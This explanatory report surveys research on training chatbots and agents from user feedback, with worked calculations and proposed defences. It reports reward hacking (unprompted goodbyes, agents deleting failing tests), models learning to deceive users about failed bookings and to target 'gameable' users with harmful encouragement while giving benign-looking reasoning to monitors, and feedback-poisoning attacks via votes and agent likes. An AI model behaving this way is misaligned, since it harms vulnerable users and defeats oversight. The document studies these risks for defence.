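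They first chose hearts as the signal because hearts were common enough at Meta's scale, clearly positive, and more strongly associated with users coming back in their second week than thumbs-ups were. They then trained the reward model on a million examples, making 10% of them hearts so that it had enough to learn from. The model estimates the probability that a reply in a given conversation will get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta measured in live tests.

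Finally, they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. For each request, the model wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest score, while a penalty kept it from moving too far from its starting point. In all three versions, the weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The weight for hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

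| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test, compared with the baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to adversarial requests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version received at least a million requests in the live test. The 28% rise is far too large to be due to chance, though it is only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The moderate version's gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues write that the method maintains helpfulness and safety, but both fell in their own results.

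The goodbyes were a case of reward hacking. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned the association, and the chatbot began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. In one example it answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." In another, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

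The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the team considered it useful only for tone. It sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot turns them down. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where warmth can easily become sycophancy.

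To limit the hacking, Han and colleagues tried several weights and found the moderate one acceptable. For later work, they suggest a stricter rule that rewards a reply for predicted hearts only if its helpfulness score is already high. This would address the misplaced goodbyes, because a helpfulness model should give a farewell a low score when the user has just said hello, but not when the user is leaving.

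### Learning from the next message

A heart reaction gives the model one bit of information about a whole reply. A message such as "you should have checked the file first" also indicates what to change. Two methods from 2026 are designed to use such corrections in training.

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on people's own computers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, train the model behind it while people use it:

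1. The system pairs each reply or action with whatever comes next, such as the user's answer or an error message.
2. A judge model reads the pair and scores the reply as 1, −1 or 0.
3. If the next message contains a usable correction, the judge also rewrites it as a short hint.
4. The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates which words the same model would now prefer. From several candidate hints, it picks the one that leaves the model's most likely words most nearly unchanged, because a hint that changes them too much makes training unstable.
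5. An update combines the score with the word-by-word preferences. The system makes one after every 16 examples.

Scores are available for almost every reply but carry little information. Hints are rarer but more informative. Wang and colleagues tested the two together on a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, all played by another language model. A single model shared by all three users took about 10 sessions on average to learn their preferences, compared with 14 using scores alone and 30 using hints alone. When each user had a separate model, learning took 15 sessions, no better than two existing tools that store notes without changing the model's weights.

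The preferences were simple. The teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!", so the measure of success did not include whether the grades were right. The simulated student wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written. The agent learned to write them that way, which would have made a real teacher's job harder.

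Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the judge. Their method, a form of self-distillation, trains a model to imitate what it would have done if it had known what the user was about to say. After the user replies, the system calculates the probability of each token in the model's original answer twice, once as before and once with the user's reply included in the prompt:

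signal for a token = log( probability with the user's reply ÷ probability without it )

A positive signal makes the token more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user complains that they wanted only yes or no. Once this complaint is in the model's prompt, the words after "YES" become less likely. If the probability of one of them fell from 0.6 to 0.06, its signal would be log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3. If the user had instead moved on to ask for 27 × 4, the probabilities would hardly have changed, and the model would have learned almost nothing.

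The researchers trained on 14,000 real WildChat conversations, chosen because they contained signs of feedback. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five main measures, including a rise from 49.3% to 51.9% on a benchmark that compares its answers with a reference model's. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 8 points on that benchmark but lost about 1 point on hard mathematics and coding questions. With randomly picked conversations, the larger model gained only 1.4 points on the comparison benchmark and became slightly worse at the hard questions. Choosing conversations with signs of feedback therefore accounts for part of the improvement, which is consistent with the noise Liu and colleagues found in the same source. The conversations were old logs from other models, so this part of the study did not test a live system.

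The researchers again used simulated users to test personalisation. After the model had trained on 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred it to the original in more than 85% of comparisons. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted.

This flexibility is also the main danger. Under idealised assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their method maximises the hidden preferences of whoever is using the model, including someone who wants help with a fraud. They acknowledge that the method cannot by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones, and suggest that the prompt used to reread an answer could include principles for interpreting feedback. Wang and colleagues likewise acknowledge that misleading corrections or malicious instructions may poison a model trained with OpenClaw-RL, and say that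 the system needs stronger filtering of its training data. Neither paper tests these defences, which a later section discusses.

### Whether users expose reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, because a model can exploit flaws anywhere in the system that collects and scores reactions. But they argue that it is harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get their work done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". In a simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score.

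This is plausible when users can see the failure. If Composer's code does not run, the programmer will undo the edit or complain, so training doesn't need a simulation of every way code can break. But Composer's history shows that visibility isn't enough. A programmer could see each needless question, but the reward did not count the annoyance, and Cursor caught the problem only by monitoring the editing rate. Broken tool calls were also failures, but Cursor's rule discarded the evidence of them.

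The argument also depends on users disliking the hack. The version of Meta's chatbot that received the most hearts also said goodbye most often, so the reactions didn't reveal the problem. The researchers found it by reading replies and counting words. People who praised successful jailbreaks saw exactly what the model had done and were pleased, since any harm would fall on someone else.

The argument no longer holds when users cannot see the failure. Suppose a coding agent learns to hide error messages instead of fixing their causes. More programs seem to work, and the share of edits that users accept rises from 70% to 75%. If an accepted edit gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one −1, the average reward rises by 0.1. Each time a user discovers the trick in time to reject the edit, the reward for that edit drops by 2, from 1 to −1. Training therefore discourages the trick only if users catch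 it in more than 5% of all edits. If they catch it in 1%, training makes it more common.

These numbers are invented, but Composer does usually receive its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a security hole may go unnoticed for months. Developers can increase v by running tests that the agent cannot see, having experts review a random sample of accepted work, and tracing later bug reports back to the edits that caused them. Chatbot developers can similarly check the facts in replies that users liked.

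Jackson and colleagues expect Composer's feedback to change as agents take on longer tasks. Users will react less often, but the signal should be clearer because they will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. However, they will be judging whether the result seems to work. A user who comes back after three hours will have seen fewer of the steps, and may not notice that the agent got the tests to pass by deleting one that failed.

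## How training on approval teaches flattery and manipulation

A reward doesn't record why the user was pleased, so a coding agent that deletes a failing test can get the same reward as one that fixes the code. An agent can raise its reward by doing better work, but also by misrepresenting its work, complimenting the user, or changing the user so that they like its usual output more.

The agent can find these methods through random variation in its answers, without a plan. Suppose an answer gets a reward of 1 if the user approves and 0 otherwise, and a flattering opening raises the approval rate from 60% to 63%. The opening then adds 0.03 to the average reward per answer, and updates will make it more common until a penalty elsewhere in the reward exceeds that gain.

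### Sycophancy in annotators' choices

Chatbots first learned from the approval of paid annotators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied such choices in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that annotators were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored it higher.

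So the data rewarded sycophancy, but a model can also learn flattery from the human writing it trains on before RLHF. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) still called it unclear how much comes from each. RLHF can also teach models something worse than agreement. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that it can teach them to mislead annotators into accepting wrong answers to factual and coding questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o update then exposed the public to the flattery.

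A model usually has no information about the annotator rating its responses, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general. With a user, it has the conversation and often a stored profile. Williams and colleagues studied how a model would use that information if it were trained on users' approval.

### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO needs only answers marked good or bad. It makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely, and it doesn't require two answers to the same request, which suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that companies collect for free. Each round had four steps:

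1. The current model held conversations with simulated users, one for each of 160 starting situations per environment.
2. A second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. From 160 conversations, that leaves ten of each.
4. They trained the model once on these examples and returned to the first step with the new version.

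Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 128,000 starting situations across four settings. The chatbot could get positive feedback from the simulated users by harmful means. The researchers stopped training when the ratings stopped rising and kept the highest-rated version, as a company probably would.

| Setting | Starting situations | What happens | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | A user describes an urge to drink, gamble, steal or hurt someone | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
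| Booking assistance | 12,800 | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | To claim success, talk the user out of the booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Action advice | 25,600 | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | 12,800 | A user's question reveals their politics | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

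In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked whether to take heroin before a critic's visit, and the trained model called it a great idea. In the action-advice setting, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug would hardly matter. When a restaurant-booking tool returned an error with an instruction not to give the user false information, the model still said it had reserved the table.

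The original model behaved well in almost all of these situations, although it already tended to agree with people about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The model found new behaviour only through random variation in its answers, as KTO includes no special search for harmful behaviour. The same pattern appeared in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and with a simpler method that trains the model to imitate only the best conversations.

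Some of the habits also spread to new settings. In the longer 2024 version of the paper, Williams and colleagues reported that the model trained only on action advice began to lie about bookings when they tested it in the booking setting.

### When only 2% of users are gameable

Every user is gameable in the booking setting because no user can see the error. This is much less plausible in the therapy setting, since many people with an addiction would be grateful for a chatbot that talked them out of a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of gameable users, who rewarded validation, and other users, who rewarded honest, supportive advice.

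When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still treating the others properly. It told them apart by notes in its prompt, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The researchers gave the trained model two nearly identical accounts of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his wife should be more submissive and his staff more afraid of him.

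A short calculation shows when such targeting pays. Let q be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the model can see. A harmful reply gains g in reward if the user is gameable and loses l if not, so it raises the average reward when:

q·g > (1 − q)·l

If g and l are equal, q has to be above 50%. With 2% of users gameable, the odds that a user is gameable start at 1 to 49, so the model needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest, and the notes contained one.

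Williams and colleagues then varied the clues:

- When the only difference was the user's favourite colour, the model learned that people who liked red were gameable and people who liked blue were not. It learned this faster than it had with the word "gullible", perhaps because that word made it more careful at first.
- With no notes and only subtle differences between the users' messages, it struggled in conversations with a single reply but had no trouble in conversations with two.
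- With identical opening messages, it had to find out during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

Half the users were gameable in these follow-up tests, so even a weak clue about which ones they were could increase the model's reward. If only 2% were gameable, showing the behaviour to 75% of them and 20% of other users would not increase reward, because the other users would outnumber them 49 to 1 and the behaviour would be less than four times as common with gameable users. The 2% result therefore depends on a strong clue. Chatbots with a memory of each user are likely to have such clues, and hiding the user's profile during training would help only until the conversation revealed the same information.

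If a company trains a separate add-on to the model for each user, the version for a gameable user learns only from that person's approval, so it needs no clue that the user is gameable. Williams and colleagues expect this to make the problem worse. Limiting an update to one person is still safer for most other errors.

### Why safety data and filters fell short

The researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixing standard safety examples into every round of training (up to 75% of the data), only slightly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

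They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a list of written principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, most clearly in the therapy setting, but no version was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies but led to manipulation that was harder to notice. In one case, the booking tool failed when a user who had mentioned a worry about subtitles wanted a film festival pass. The model trained without a filter invented a price and available dates. With a filter, the trained model instead agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a pass, so the user never learned that the booking had failed. The judge could see the failure,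 and its instructions even gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

A filter of this kind removes crude lies from the approved conversations, so the next round trains on whatever pleased the user and the judge did not flag. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiments, Carroll (2024) compared the process to whack-a-mole, because users' feedback still rewards manipulation after each detector has removed one form of it. In the therapy and political settings, the judge filtered well and most of what passed was mild, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases.

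Once training has selected for conversations that a judge accepts, that judge's approval is weak evidence that the model is safe. This is a good reason to keep at least one judge out of training and use it only to check the finished model.

At the same talk, someone asked whether a company could detect gameable users and exclude their feedback from training. Carroll found the idea interesting but had no results on it. Excluding the feedback would remove much of the incentive to target these users. However, the company would have to classify its users by how easily they can be manipulated, which is sensitive information, and the chatbot would stop learning from the excluded users' legitimate complaints.

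### Why the standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues evaluated the trained models on two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Lower scores are better on all three. The first measures how far a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether the model's comments on a poem or argument change when the user claims to have written it, or to like or dislike it. The third measures the share of unfinished sentences for which the model writes at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts.

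| Model | Quiz answers | Comments on work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The booking model had learned to lie about failed bookings, yet its test scores were the same as before training. The model with 2% gameable users scored slightly better than the original, and the one with added safety data scored much better, though it still encouraged addictions. The tests did detect something when all users were gameable, but they will not reveal a behaviour that depends on a particular kind of user, because their questions don't indicate what kind of user is asking.

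Questioning the model didn't expose the harmful behavior either. When Williams and colleagues asked a therapy model whether it is ever excusable to recommend drug use, it answered that it never is. When they had it write out its reasoning before replying to users, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the person, even in cases designed to make that difficult. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the instructions pressed it hard to explain its motives. Still, a monitor checking the reasoning for bad intent would have found mostly expressions of concern for the user.

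Reading real conversations works better if reviewers read enough of them. If a model misbehaves only with 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with an affected user. With 150 conversations, the chance falls to about 5%. Reviewers can do better by sampling separately from groups that might be vulnerable, such as people who use the chatbot every night or who mention an addiction.

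### Would real users teach the same thing?

The obvious objection is that no real people took part. The researchers wrote the instructions that made gameable users reward validation, and they made the booking tool fail every time. In the action-advice setting, simulated users who took the harmful step always had a good experience afterwards, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

Williams and colleagues reply that repeated releases to real people would be expensive and, with subjects like addiction, perhaps unethical. They add that the result requires only a small minority of users who reward harmful answers, and that it is hard to believe no such users exist. Wen and colleagues did use real people and found a milder version of the same effect. Williams and colleagues consider that a conservative estimate of what would happen with users, because the people in that study were annotators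 and the model knew little about them.

The second point is persuasive. The argument about annotators is weaker, because users have the advantage of experiencing the result. A traveller whose agent lied about booking a room finds out at the hotel, but an annotator may never learn of the lie. If the traveller's complaint reaches the training data, the agent is rewarded less for lying.

Feedback is also much sparser in practice than in the simulation, which scored every conversation. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, a million messages would yield about 20 hearts from a 2% minority, assuming they react as often as everyone else. A small company might never collect enough hearts to teach its model the pattern, but a large one would, and a reward model that predicts hearts could then apply the pattern to every message.

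Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known incidents of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on users' feedback. This suggests that the training may have caused the incidents, but nobody outside those companies can tell whether it did.

The experiment shows that this kind of training produces targeted manipulation if some users reward it and the model can recognise them. It cannot show how many such users there are, but a large study in *Science* now provides some evidence on what real people reward.

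### Real people and flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama 3 family, endorse what a user has done. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was wrong. They chose 2,000 posts in which readers had voted against the writer, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. When users described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

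These percentages count only answers that clearly took a side. For the harmful acts, a median of 1,432 out of 6,560 answers did so, which means a typical model clearly endorsed roughly one act in ten. The models are also several generations old.

The rest of the study measured the effect on 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit vote had gone against them, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to validate them or to disapprove.

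People who received the flattering version felt more strongly that they were right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

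Yet they rated the flattering model's responses 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and in the live chats were 13% more willing to come back to it with similar questions. Some called it objective or honest. A company that trained on these ratings would choose the flattering model, and so would one that, like Meta, chose its training signal by return visits.

A colder, more machine-like tone did not change flattery's effect on people's sense of being right. Neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI, although they trusted it less when they knew. Cheng and colleagues found few traits that protected people, so this mild vulnerability is fairly common, unlike the kind in the simulation, which affected 2% of users.

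The study has limits. It compared flattery with disapproval because readers tended to take neutral replies as agreement, so part of the difference may come from criticism lowering people's confidence. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some of the people the chatbot validated may have been in the right. The researchers also measured intentions after one session and didn't check whether anyone later apologised.

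### When the agent changes what people want

Participants rated the chatbot just after it had changed how they saw their own dispute. Ordinary RL cannot represent this change because it assumes a fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a variable θ for everything in a person's mind that affects their judgement, such as their tastes, beliefs and mood. Each of the agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. A developer then has to choose which θ to use when adding up the rewards.

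Suppose a user of a video app values a healthy video at 1 and an addictive one at 0.2. After seeing one addictive video, the user values each further one at 2, while healthy ones stay at 1. The app shows ten videos. Ten healthy ones are worth 10 by any of the user's tastes. For ten addictive ones, the total depends on who judges:

- by the user's tastes at each moment: 0.2 + 9 × 2 = 18.2
- by the user's original tastes: 10 × 0.2 = 2
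- by the user's tastes at the end: 10 × 2 = 20

An app that maximises current enjoyment will get the user hooked, and the user will report being happy with it. But judged by the user's original tastes, they will have received only a fifth of the value they could have had.

The original tastes are not always the right ones. Suppose the addictive videos were string quartets, which bore the listener at first and delight them later. The numbers would be the same, but we would call the system a good music teacher. Carroll and colleagues give their own examples in which the mathematics stays the same but we reverse our judgement when the story changes. The data cannot settle which tastes should count, so the developer has to make a moral choice.

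### Eight standards and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards a developer might adopt, several of which correspond roughly to existing methods. Recommender systems that use RL tend to maximise current tastes, as did TAMER, in which people supplied the rewards by hand. In RLHF, people judge an answer after it is complete, so the method is closer to maximising final tastes.

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
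|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Anything goes if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It holds people to views they might outgrow |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the agent | The agent cannot help people improve beyond that, and may still influence them badly |
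| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the agent must leave its natural development alone | Often the agent may do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | The person's, for the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the agent cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that someone has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and pursuing those values can still change the person |
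| ParetoUD | Every version of the person must prefer the agent to no agent | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The initial standard fails in surprising ways, though it looks the safest. If a user is already hooked when they join the video app, the app will keep them hooked, because that is best by their starting tastes. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that follows his original ambition coaches him into becoming a poet and then keeps him one, however miserable he becomes.

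ParetoUD is the researchers' proposal. Among the policies that every version of the person prefers to having no agent, it selects one that cannot be improved for one version without making another worse off. The researchers worry that it is too strict, but in the video example it is too lenient, because having no app is a low bar. Suppose that without the app the user's time is worth 0.5 per step by either set of tastes, or 5 in total. Showing ten addictive videos fails the test, since they are worth only 2 by the original tastes. But six addictive videos and four healthy ones are worth 5.2 by the original tastes and 16 by the hooked ones. That mixture passes, so the app may get the user hooked as long as it also shows them enough healthy videos.

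Developers sometimes hope to avoid the choice by making the agent short-sighted. In the video example, this works for a new user if the app looks only one step ahead. One addictive video gives a reward of 0.2 and one healthy video gives 1, so the app shows the healthy one. If the app looks two steps ahead, getting the user hooked gives a total of 2.2 and showing healthy videos gives 2, so it gets the user hooked. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of tastes. If the changed person gives a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could, an agent that maximises reward under the person's current tastes will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead.

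Clickbait, by contrast, earns a click now but loses trust later, so only an agent that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, and the fatigue term in HeartSteps serves the same purpose for walking prompts. No single horizon is safe for both kinds of influence. For chatbots, the danger of long horizons is still mostly theoretical. Williams and colleagues had little success training over as many as ten turns. In their longer account, they attribute this to unstable training, which produced no more harm than training over one or two turns.

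### Incentives that appear when training changes

A short-sighted agent can also become long-sighted without anyone intending it. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike describe the underlying problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data caused by its own behaviour. For example, a recommender trained to predict clicks can improve its score by learning more about its users, or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. The incentive to change the users is hidden as long as the algorithm doesn't act on it, but a change in how the developers train the algorithm can cause it to start doing so.

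Choosing between versions could have that effect. A company might train two versions of the video app to maximise only the next view, and by chance one shows a few more addictive videos to new users. The company runs both for a month and releases the one that people enjoyed more. Judged by users' current tastes, ten addictive videos score 18.2 and ten healthy ones score 10, so the company releases the version that gets people hooked, although neither version planned beyond one video. A company that chooses its updates by monthly retention is optimising over months, even if its training code optimises over a shorter period.

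This makes the choice of test measure as important as the choice of reward. Cursor tests Composer by counting the edits programmers keep and the messages in which they express dissatisfaction, and what programmers want is unlikely to change during an experiment. For a companion chatbot, return visits are a much riskier measure, because the chatbot can increase them by making people lonelier.

### Charging the agent for changing people

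Another approach is to estimate how an agent would change people and penalise it for unwanted changes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses past behaviour to train a model of how users' tastes develop under different recommendations, so the developer can predict the effect of a new policy before release. The developer then defines which shifts are "safe", for example by using as a reference users' initial tastes or the tastes they would have under random recommendations. Training penalises the recommender for moving users away from that reference.

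In the video example, suppose the penalty is λ for every step at which the user's tastes differ from the original ones. Ten addictive videos then earn 18.2 − 9λ, while ten healthy ones earn 10, so the app chooses the healthy ones once λ is above about 0.91. With λ = 1, it chooses them in a session of any length, because the first addictive video earns only 0.2 and each later one earns 2 − 1 = 1, the same as a healthy one.

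In simulation, the penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to safe shifts than the others. The learned user model also ranked recommenders in the same order as the simulation's true values. A real company doesn't have those true values, so it can check whether the model predicts people's clicks but must infer from those clicks what they want. The researchers had not yet tried the method on real users.

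The penalty also depends on which changes the developer counts as safe. HeartSteps would have succeeded if a user who disliked walking came to enjoy it, but a penalty based on the user's original tastes would penalize the app for that change. A developer could ask people when they sign up which changes they would welcome, and exempt those from the penalty. This would work for the walker but less well for Alice, an example from Carroll and colleagues, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later orders it to get her a burger. The developer has to decide in advance whether Alice can cancel her first instruction, and should make that decision with her when she isn't hungry.

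## Keeping hostile users from steering the agent

Users who reward a flattering answer usually like it, but others give dishonest feedback. Feedback poisoning means giving feedback in order to teach an agent something harmful or false.

### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that its developers had used anonymised public data to train its language, and that it recorded conversations so it could adapt to each person. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within 24 hours, users had got it to post racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*.

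eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, who led the company's research division, apologised and promised that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Neither statement explains how the users manipulated Tay. eWeek describes Tay parroting people at first and then producing offensive posts of its own. Parroting requires no learning, and a developer can stop it by removing a feature. If the later posts came from what Tay had learned, Microsoft would have had to find and undo the bad lessons. Tay became the standard warning about learning from the public, but these accounts don't establish how much learning was involved.

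### Teaching a falsehood with votes

Tay's abuse was obvious to anyone who read its posts. A patient attacker would teach a model something that looks normal, such as a false fact or a careless way of writing code. An ordinary chatbot user can't write the answers the model trains on, but can choose the prompt and vote on the reply. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is enough to change a model for all its users.

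The researchers simulated an attacker who prompted the model to give sometimes a good answer and sometimes a bad one, then upvoted the bad ones. They mixed 200 of these examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on the votes using KTO, the same method that produced targeted manipulation in Williams and colleagues' simulations. They then tested the model without the attacker's prompts, first on questions that offered two answers and then on open questions.

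| What the attacker taught | Bad answer chosen from two | Bad answer to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal, the "wag", is real | 65%, up from 5% | Almost no effect |
| False financial headlines | 81%, up from 34% | Almost no effect |
| Code that skips a website's security check | 53% | 60% |

Scores on a short general-knowledge test barely moved, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the change.

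The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile votes all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes on other subjects do little to counter them.

The results for facts are weaker than they first appear, because a model that picks at random between two answers is wrong half the time. In open questions, the false answer appeared in only 16% of replies, even when half of 10,000 examples were hostile. The result for code is more worrying, probably because the model could already write the request both ways, and the hostile examples only had to make the careless way more likely.

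The researchers also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better. They call its results comparable, but they report effects of only 11% on two-answer questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They simulated the feedback logs and trained only small models. Commercial systems may also have filters they couldn't test.

*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden loyalties in AI systems, identifies thumbs-up ratings as a way to poison a model without inside access. Methods that learn from users' next messages, such as OpenClaw-RL, may give an attacker more control, because the attacker can write the correction as well as rate the response.

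### Why a small share of votes can be enough

Suppose a model learns from 10,000 votes and an attacker casts 200 of them. That is 2%, which looks harmless. But if all 200 are about a rare topic on which honest users cast only 50 votes, the attacker's share is

200 / (200 + 50) = 80%

On a popular topic with 5,000 honest votes, the same 200 hostile votes would make up less than 4% of the total. To keep the attacker's share of the rare topic below 20%, the developer could let through at most 12 hostile votes.

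A developer who monitors only the overall quality of feedback will miss an attack concentrated on one narrow topic. Counting votes by topic helps, but the developer must first decide how narrow each topic should be. If "medicine" is a single topic, 200 votes about one uncommon drug are hard to notice among thousands about headaches.

### Steering an agent through its own likes

An attacker may not need to cast any votes. Some people let AI agents manage their social media accounts, and the posts that the agent likes affect what the platform shows it next. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, simulated an attack on this loop. Their recommender scored each post as follows:

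score = similarity to user's profile × (1 + average similarity to recently liked posts)

The attacker plants a series of posts in advance. The first ones match the user's interests closely, and each later group matches them a little less. Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.8 to the profile and 0.6 to the recent likes, for a score of 1.28. A planted post has a similarity of only 0.7 to the profile but 0.95 to the planted posts that the agent has just liked. Its score is about 1.37, so it ranks higher.

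The researchers ran 400 rounds for each of 50 simulated users, with 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones. In each round, the agent saw ten posts drawn from the 100 with the highest scores. Posts from the last planted group took an average of 179 to 247 rounds to first fill half the feed, depending on the language model behind the agent. Between 48 and 68 planted posts became candidates for the feed only because of the likes, since they matched the profile too poorly to qualify otherwise.

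Every like was sincere and came from a real account, so a filter for fake votes would not catch the attack. The recommender only updated a list of the last five likes and did not retrain a model. Counting the last 10 or 20 likes instead slowed the attack a little, and giving likes more weight sped it up. The simulation left out other people's likes and the age of posts, both of which might weaken the attack on a real platform. A platform could defend against this by choosing part of every feed without using the agent's likes, but the feed would be less personal.

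### Limits, delays and fact checks

The simplest defence against one account casting 200 hostile votes on a rare topic is to limit how many votes count from each account. If training uses at most five votes per account on a topic, the attacker needs 40 accounts instead of one. Accounts are easy to create unless the developer ties them to something like a phone number, which reduces honest users' privacy. The limit also discards most of the work of a specialist who corrects the model 30 times on the subject they know best.

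A developer can also hold back sudden bursts of feedback. If a topic that normally gets five votes a week gets 200 in a day, the developer can hold those votes until someone has reviewed them. This delays the correction when the burst is genuine, for instance when a software update breaks the agent's advice and hundreds of users complain at once. An attacker can avoid the check by casting five votes a week for 40 weeks. Holding votes for review is also harder when the training cycle is as short as Composer's five hours.

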